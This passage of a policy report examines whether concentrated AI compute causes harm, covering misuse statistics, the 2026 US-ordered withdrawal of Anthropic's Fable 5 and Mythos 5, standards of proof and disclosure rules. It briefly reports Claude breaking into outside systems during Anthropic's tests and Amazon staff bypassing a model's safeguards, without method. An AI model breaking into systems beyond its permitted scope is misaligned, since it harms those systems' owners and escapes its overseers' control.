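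Developers could measure their detection rates by asking outside testers to pose as criminals. Suppose the careful developer catches 30 of 50 testers and the other catches 5 of 50. Dividing each developer's reported cases by its detection rate gives the correct estimate of 1,000 abusers for both. The careful developer's 95% interval is roughly 800 to 1,300, while the other's is roughly 450 to 3,000, because the correction is less precise when detection is worse. Real criminals may also be better at hiding than the testers.

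The number of abusers a developer bans can also overstate how many it stops, because some may switch to another model. If a developer bans 600 people and 400 of them carry on with an open model that works just as well, the bans prevent crimes by at most 200 people. Counting bans would then overstate the policy's effect at least threefold.

### What threat reports and incident databases count

Since 2024 the largest developers have published reports on criminals and foreign governments that misuse their models. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic's August 2025 report described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. In November Anthropic reported that a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had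 succeeded in a few cases.

These cases are evidence that outsiders misuse closed models and that developers catch some of this misuse, but they don't measure how much misuse there is. A developer chooses which cases to describe and usually doesn't say how many it missed. The unit also varies, since one campaign against 17 organisations could count as 1 case or 17. Nobody knows what share of the networks OpenAI found, so its total of 40, or two a month, doesn't show that misuse is rare among its hundreds of millions of users.

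Changes in monitoring make the 2025 and 2026 reports hard to compare. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company began requiring 30-day retention of customer data with its Fable 5 model, partly to study attempts to bypass the safeguards. If its later reports contain more cases, the reason may be that investigators had more records to search.

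Public databases have different gaps. The AI Incident Database's 362 incidents for 2025 come largely from news coverage, so it probably omits failed attacks that companies kept quiet. It also includes accidents, which a study of misuse must remove. The cases in which Claude broke into outside systems during Anthropic's own tests, for example, were serious, but nobody had deliberately used Claude to do harm.

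Neither source is likely to reveal misuse by insiders. A developer has little reason to publish a report on its own chief executive, and a government can classify what its agencies do. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that some insider has seriously misused a frontier model, and a 10% chance that the public would know about such misuse if it had happened. Finding no public case should lower the researcher's estimate of misuse only from 20% to about 18%.

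Known cases of misuse may be only a small share of the total. In 2013 the inspector general of America's National Security Agency told a senator about 12 substantiated cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance powers, some to spy on their partners. Several came to light because the employees confessed, so the count may leave out others who kept quiet.

Testing safeguards against misuse by insiders may be better than waiting for an abuse. A company's board could secretly authorise a senior executive to ask staff for a model without safeguards and with no record of its use. If staff at several companies handed it over without a second person's approval, that would be good evidence of control, the first link in the chain. It would not show that any executive wanted to abuse that control.

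### The models that disappeared for 19 days

In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. This is probably the clearest example so far of a state using its control over frontier AI, which raises the question of what gave the state that control.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of its Mythos model. Two days later Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers, gave officials a report on how Amazon staff had bypassed some of the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the flaw with the Treasury Secretary, though Fortune (2026) reports that he said he was worried about every frontier developer's models. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company got 90 minutes to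 pull its newest model.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the limits on Mythos 5. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July.

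The order went to the developer, and nothing in the public record suggests that officials told Amazon or Google to switch off any chips. It treated letting a foreigner use a model over the internet as an export, which Mayer Brown says conflicts with the department's three earlier opinions on remote access to software. Changing one fact at a time shows what the order depended on.

| If this had been different | Would the order still have removed access? |
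|---|---|
| A hundred cloud companies owned the chips that ran Claude | Yes, because Anthropic would still decide who could use it |
| Fifty American developers had equally good models | Yes for Claude, but customers could switch unless the government sent fifty orders |
| Anthropic had already published the models' weights | No, because people could keep running their copies |
| The developer and its chips were in a country outside American influence | Probably not |

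The government's leverage in June therefore came mainly from its legal authority over a developer that had kept its model closed. The order mattered more because there were few frontier developers, so customers had few equally good alternatives. Concentrated compute was at most an indirect source of that leverage, since it may have helped make Anthropic one of those few developers.

Amazon's compute may have helped its warning reach senior officials. In a statement reported by GDN Online, Amazon said governments often ask for its views on security risks because it is a leading cloud provider. A small security company could have found the same flaw, but its chief executive might not have reached the Treasury Secretary the same day. A researcher could check whether officials ignored similar warnings from smaller companies. If they did, Amazon's size probably helped, though it would still be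 hard to separate the effect of its cloud business from that of its overall size.

The episode provides very little evidence about whether the withdrawal prevented misuse. If criminals would have used the models for one serious attack a year, the expected number in 19 days is about 0.05, so there would probably have been no attack with or without the withdrawal. Sources also disagree about how much the flaw mattered. Anthropic said the demonstration found only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the problem, while a source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix it.

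It is just as unclear whether the government abused its power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the order unprecedented and notes speculation that officials singled out Anthropic, since the Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated. According to S&P Global (2026), export-control chief Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

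Some checks worked. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, members of Congress questioned Kessler in public, and the controls lasted less than three weeks. But the hearing came after the controls ended, and no court appears to have ruled before then. The public also knew about the order because Anthropic announced it and hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product. A secret order to give officials special access would have been much harder to detect.

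The number of developers may matter most when the government asks developers to limit access instead of ordering them to. On 26 June, according to Mayer Brown, another developer said it was releasing its new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Anthropic had earlier withdrawn a telecom company's access to Mythos without any threat of export controls, the source close to the company told Axios. Officials can make requests like these by phone when there are five frontier developers, but they would probably need a law if there were five hundred.

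## How much evidence is enough, and who holds the data

The Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models a day after Amazon gave officials a report about a flaw. A scientist or a court would want much more evidence before concluding that something caused harm. How much evidence someone needs that concentrated compute causes harm therefore depends on what they plan to do with it. For most decisions, today's public evidence is thin, partly because companies hold the most useful records and don't have to publish them.

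### Four standards of proof

Researchers who claim that one thing causes another usually need a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect, and they want other researchers to find the same thing. The chance that a finding is false can still be much higher than 5%. Suppose researchers test 100 possible harms of concentration, of which 10 are real, and their studies detect a real harm 80% of the time. On average, they will find 8 real harms and 4 or 5 that don't exist, so more than a third of their findings will be false. The threshold also stays the same however much is at stake.

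European competition law sets a different test for abuse by a dominant company. Under the guidelines that the European Commission (2026) adopted in September, officials generally have to show that the company's conduct went beyond normal competition and could exclude rivals. The possible effect must be "more than hypothetical", but officials need not prove that it happened or that customers suffered directly. The conduct need only have made exclusion more likely, even if other causes contributed. The Commission presumes that exclusive dealing harms competition unless the company shows otherwise.

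A finding of abuse may therefore establish only the second link in the chain from concentration to harm, which is that a company used its control. On its own, such a finding does not prove that customers paid more.

Dominance would probably be hard to establish in AI compute. The Commission treats a share of 50% or more over a sustained period as evidence of dominance, and considers dominance generally unlikely below 40%. Google, the largest owner, has about 25% of the world's compute. But the Commission allows exceptions where customers depend on a company or its rivals face serious capacity limits, which could apply in a chip shortage. One company could also have a much higher share of a narrower market, such as large clusters available for rent in Europe.

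Merger authorities have to predict harm before it occurs, and they have a deadline, so they can't wait for more data as a scientist could. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on the Commission's decision to block a merger of two British mobile networks. The law firm A&O Shearman explains that the Commission must show that harm to competition is "more likely than not". The court said that the need to predict calls for great care but also rules out a particularly high standard of proof. According to Chilling Competition (2023), a blog on competition law, the same standard applies whether the Commission approves a merger or blocks it, and whether the companies are competitors or supplier and customer.

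Precaution can justify action on even weaker evidence. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental damage that could be serious or irreversible. People often apply the same principle to AI.

Precaution gives less guidance here than it seems to, because both concentration and its remedies could do irreversible harm. A small group that used its control of AI to seize power might be impossible to remove. Spreading frontier capabilities widely could also be irreversible, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. Anyone who invokes precaution against only one of these dangers is assuming that it is the worse one.

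### Acting too soon or too late

The best-known argument against hasty intervention is in *The Limits of Antitrust* (Easterbrook, 1984). Easterbrook argued that because courts make mistakes, legal rules should minimise the total cost of harmful practices that courts allow, good practices that they stop or deter, and the legal system itself.

He thought courts that are unsure about a business practice should lean towards excusing it. Most cooperation in business is beneficial, he argued, so a court that excuses something it does not understand will usually be right. A monopolist's high prices eventually attract competitors, but nothing automatically corrects a bad Supreme Court precedent. And a practice that makes production cheaper saves money on every unit, while a monopoly does damage only through the sales it prevents.

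Easterbrook gave an example in which a practice is harmful in 5% of cases and courts judge 10% of cases wrongly. Out of 1,000 cases, courts would correctly condemn 45 of the 50 harmful ones and wrongly condemn 95 of the 950 good ones. About two-thirds of the companies they punished would have done nothing harmful.

The result depends heavily on the 5%. If half the practices were harmful, the same courts would condemn 450 harmful practices and only 50 good ones. Easterbrook accepted this and supported strict rules against practices that are nearly always harmful, such as open price-fixing. Nobody knows how often it is harmful when cloud companies refuse or overcharge rival AI developers.

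Other scholars question his claim that markets correct themselves faster than courts do. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, accepts comparing the costs of errors but calls it a mistake to assume that new competitors reliably end monopolies or that bad precedents last longer than market power. Lambert, a law professor, also accepts the aim of minimising the total cost of errors but doubts that wrongful convictions are systematically worse than wrongful acquittals.

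The history of precedent supports both sides. Wright and Mungan (2021) defend Easterbrook in *The Easterbrook Theorem*, noting that the Supreme Court took nearly a century to drop its ban on manufacturers setting minimum retail prices. But Easterbrook's own article mentions a rule on sales territories that the court reversed after ten years. Wright and Mungan acknowledge that his assumption about the relative cost of errors is very hard to test. They calculate that if the assumption is correct, courts should demand stronger proof than "more likely than not" in monopoly cases.

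Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that waiting is the greater danger. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators know too little about a technology when it is new, and by the time they understand it, the companies behind it are powerful enough to block regulation. They also think antitrust cases are too slow, because officials must bring them one at a time, after the damage has begun. Private lawsuits may not solve this problem, since a developer that depends on a cloud company's chips has reason not to sue that company.

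They therefore want rules set in advance, such as a duty for cloud companies to treat all customers equally. They reject the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, because they think the industry's structure is fairly stable even when the technology is not.

The evidence so far fits that view better for chips than for models. Nvidia has stayed dominant, and the hyperscalers' share of compute has grown. But Anthropic, which trailed the leading model developers in 2023, had become one of them by 2026, which is the kind of correction Easterbrook expected. His argument concerns markets, though, and new competitors can't undo a coup or a catastrophic accident. Narechania and Sitaraman infer the urgency mainly from the structure of the industry and do not measure how much harder regulation becomes with each year of delay.

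How easily a government could reverse its decision may matter more than either general argument. Breaking up a cloud company would be very hard to undo, while a duty to report delivery times could expire after three years. Narechania and Sitaraman make a similar distinction. They think companies that own both chips and clouds might have real advantages, so they would not separate the two for now. They would consider equal-treatment rules.

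### When the choice flips

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a government is considering a rule that cloud companies must offer rival developers the same terms as everyone else. All the numbers are invented:

- If concentration is harmless, the rule costs $10 billion in lost investment.
- If concentration is harmful, the rule prevents $40 billion of harm, after subtracting the rule's own costs.
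- The government thinks there is a probability *p* that concentration is harmful.

Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $10 billion, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × $40 billion. The two are equal when:

*p* = cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act) = 10 / (10 + 40) = 20%

The government should act if the probability of harm is above 20%, even though harm may still be much less likely than not. A 50% threshold is right only if wrongly stopping a practice is as bad as wrongly allowing it. Wright and Mungan get a stricter standard because they assume that wrongly stopping a practice is worse.

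If a mistaken rule would last so long that it cost $60 billion, as Easterbrook might fear, the threshold would rise to 60%. If waiting let companies entrench themselves and raised the cost of inaction to $190 billion, as Narechania and Sitaraman might fear, the threshold would fall to 5%. The threshold also depends on how well the rule works. If the rule prevented only half of the original $40 billion cost of inaction, the government would need to be at least 33% sure.

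We can use the same numbers to calculate how much a study is worth. Suppose a study would find harm 80% of the time if concentration were harmful and 10% of the time if it were not.

| Probability of harm before the study | Best choice without the study | Probability if the study finds harm | Probability if it finds none | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Wait | 30% | 1% | $0.7 billion |
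| 15% | Wait | 59% | 4% | $4.0 billion |
| 30% | Act | 77% | 9% | $3.9 billion |
| 60% | Act | 92% | 25% | Nothing |

If the probability of harm is 15%, a government without the study would wait, at an expected cost of $6 billion. With the study, it would act only if the study found harm. That policy would have a 3% chance of missing a real harm, which adds $1.2 billion to the expected cost, and an 8.5% chance of a false alarm, which adds $0.85 billion. The expected cost would total about $2 billion, so the study is worth about $4 billion.

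If this government starts out thinking harm is 60% likely, the same study is worth nothing to it, because it would act whatever the result. Even a finding of no harm would only lower the probability to 25%, which is still above the threshold.

Waiting for a study also has a cost. Suppose the study takes two years, during which $8 billion of the harm would occur. If the probability of harm is 15%, the study's value falls from $4.0 billion to $3.0 billion. At 30%, where the government would otherwise have acted at once, it falls from $3.9 billion to $2.0 billion. Even with invented numbers, this calculation requires people to state the costs they are assuming. It also suggests that a good study costing a few million dollars could easily be worthwhile if the decision is close.

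### Who holds the records

Most of the data such a study would need already exist, but the companies that hold them have little reason to publish them, and current disclosure rules mostly cover other information.

California's AI law SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, but the public has no right to see the reports. The office is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

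SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in his December post that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer, so the law may not have required reports on them. The law's definition of a critical incident also leaves out ordinary misuse such as phishing.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers, but these begin only in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much researchers learn from the audits will depend on what the auditors examine and how much of their work becomes public. None of the three laws requires a cloud company to disclose who rents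 its chips.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much compute they used for training and to give this to the European Commission on request. The only information they must publish is a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can demand more information to check compliance. It could probably learn a good deal about a developer's safety testing that it would not be free to publish, because it must protect trade secrets.

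**The White House accord.** In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. They later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The auditors have no deadline to finish. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five hyperscalers, did not sign.

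Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor or what makes one independent. A developer could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them, or give an auditor a task too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the criticism seems fair. A separate government framework for vetting models before release is even less useful to researchers. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish it.

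Competition authorities have the strongest powers to obtain commercial records. The US Justice Department can demand contracts and delivery schedules from a company it is investigating. The Federal Trade Commission can also order companies to supply information for a general study, as it did for its report on AI partnerships. Both agencies must normally keep the documents confidential, but the public may see some of them at trial or read a summary in a report or decision.

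| Missing data | Who holds it | State AI laws | EU AI Act | White House accord | Antitrust demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip deliveries by customer | Chip designers, server makers, cloud companies | No | No | No | Yes, but confidential |
| Rental contracts and queues | Cloud companies, developers | No | No | No | Yes, but confidential |
| Compute spent on safety | Developers | Not directly, though an Illinois audit might cover it | Training compute only, unless the Commission asks for more | Only if an auditor examines and publishes it | Only if relevant to a competition case |
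| Misuse detected, with the number of users checked and the detection rate | Developers | Critical incidents only | Serious incidents only | Only if an auditor examines and publishes it | Unlikely |
| Refused requests for model access | Developers, rejected evaluators | No, only the role of evaluators who took part | Not routinely | Only if an auditor examines and publishes it | Only if the refusal might harm competition |

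The rules that require developers to publish information cover safety, while legal powers to obtain information about chips and contracts produce mostly confidential records. This most hinders research on market foreclosure, which depends mainly on data about contracts and queues.

One company's records may not be enough either. Epoch AI notes that chip designers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Nvidia's accounts might show that a server maker received 50,000 chips without showing who ended up with them. A researcher would have to match Nvidia's records with the server maker's and the cloud company's.

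An authority could publish some results without naming anyone, such as the average wait for chips among developers that compete with their cloud company and among similar customers that don't. But there are so few large developers that an average may reveal individual companies' data. If only two rivals rent from a cloud company, each can work out the other's wait from the average and its own. The authority might do better to let approved researchers analyse the records in a secure facility and to check their results before publication, as some national statistics offices do with confidential business data.

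Refused access is probably the easiest data gap to close, because evaluators know when a developer has turned them down. They could record each request, what they wanted to test and the answer, and publish the totals every year. This wouldn't need a new law, though it would miss evaluators who never asked.

### Eight questions for any study

These questions apply equally to a study that claims concentration is harmful and to one that claims it is harmless.

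1. Which layer is concentrated, and did the study measure who owns the compute, who rents it or who uses it?
2. What exactly got worse, and could the measure have changed just because people looked harder or counted differently?
3. What would have happened otherwise, and does that alternative have the same number of chips?
4. What else changed at the same time, such as the cost of training or the number of models?
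5. Which links between concentration and harm did the researchers observe, and which did they assume?
6. Could the study have detected an effect in the opposite direction, or a modest effect in either?
7. Who is missing from the data, and who supplied or paid for it?
8. What decision is the study meant to support, and what would a mistake cost in each direction?

In a wholly invented example, a report finds that the five hyperscalers' share of compute rose from 71% to 76% in a year, while the average number of outside teams evaluating each new frontier model fell from six to four. The report concludes that concentration has destroyed a third of independent safety scrutiny and recommends that no company be allowed to own more than 10% of the world's compute.

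The report measures who owns chips, but developers decide who may examine their models, and some developers own hardly any chips. Its measure of scrutiny counts a team with six weeks of limited access the same as one that works inside the company all year. The fall in evaluations per model could also be due to the number of models. If developers released 10 models in the first year and 18 in the second, the total number of evaluations rose from 60 to 72. The same evaluators did more work but had more models to cover, which could have happened regardless of who owned the chips.

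The report documents a change in ownership and a change in evaluations, but it has no evidence for the steps assumed to link them. Two years of data are also too few to separate an effect of concentration, good or bad, from any other trend. The report has no record of the teams that developers turned away or that gave up for lack of compute, which would be the most direct evidence for its claim.

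A 10% cap would force several of the largest companies in the world to sell data centres or stop building them, and it would be very hard to reverse. This evidence is far too weak to justify that. It might justify asking developers how many evaluators they refused and why, which would be a small burden even if concentration turned out to be harmless.
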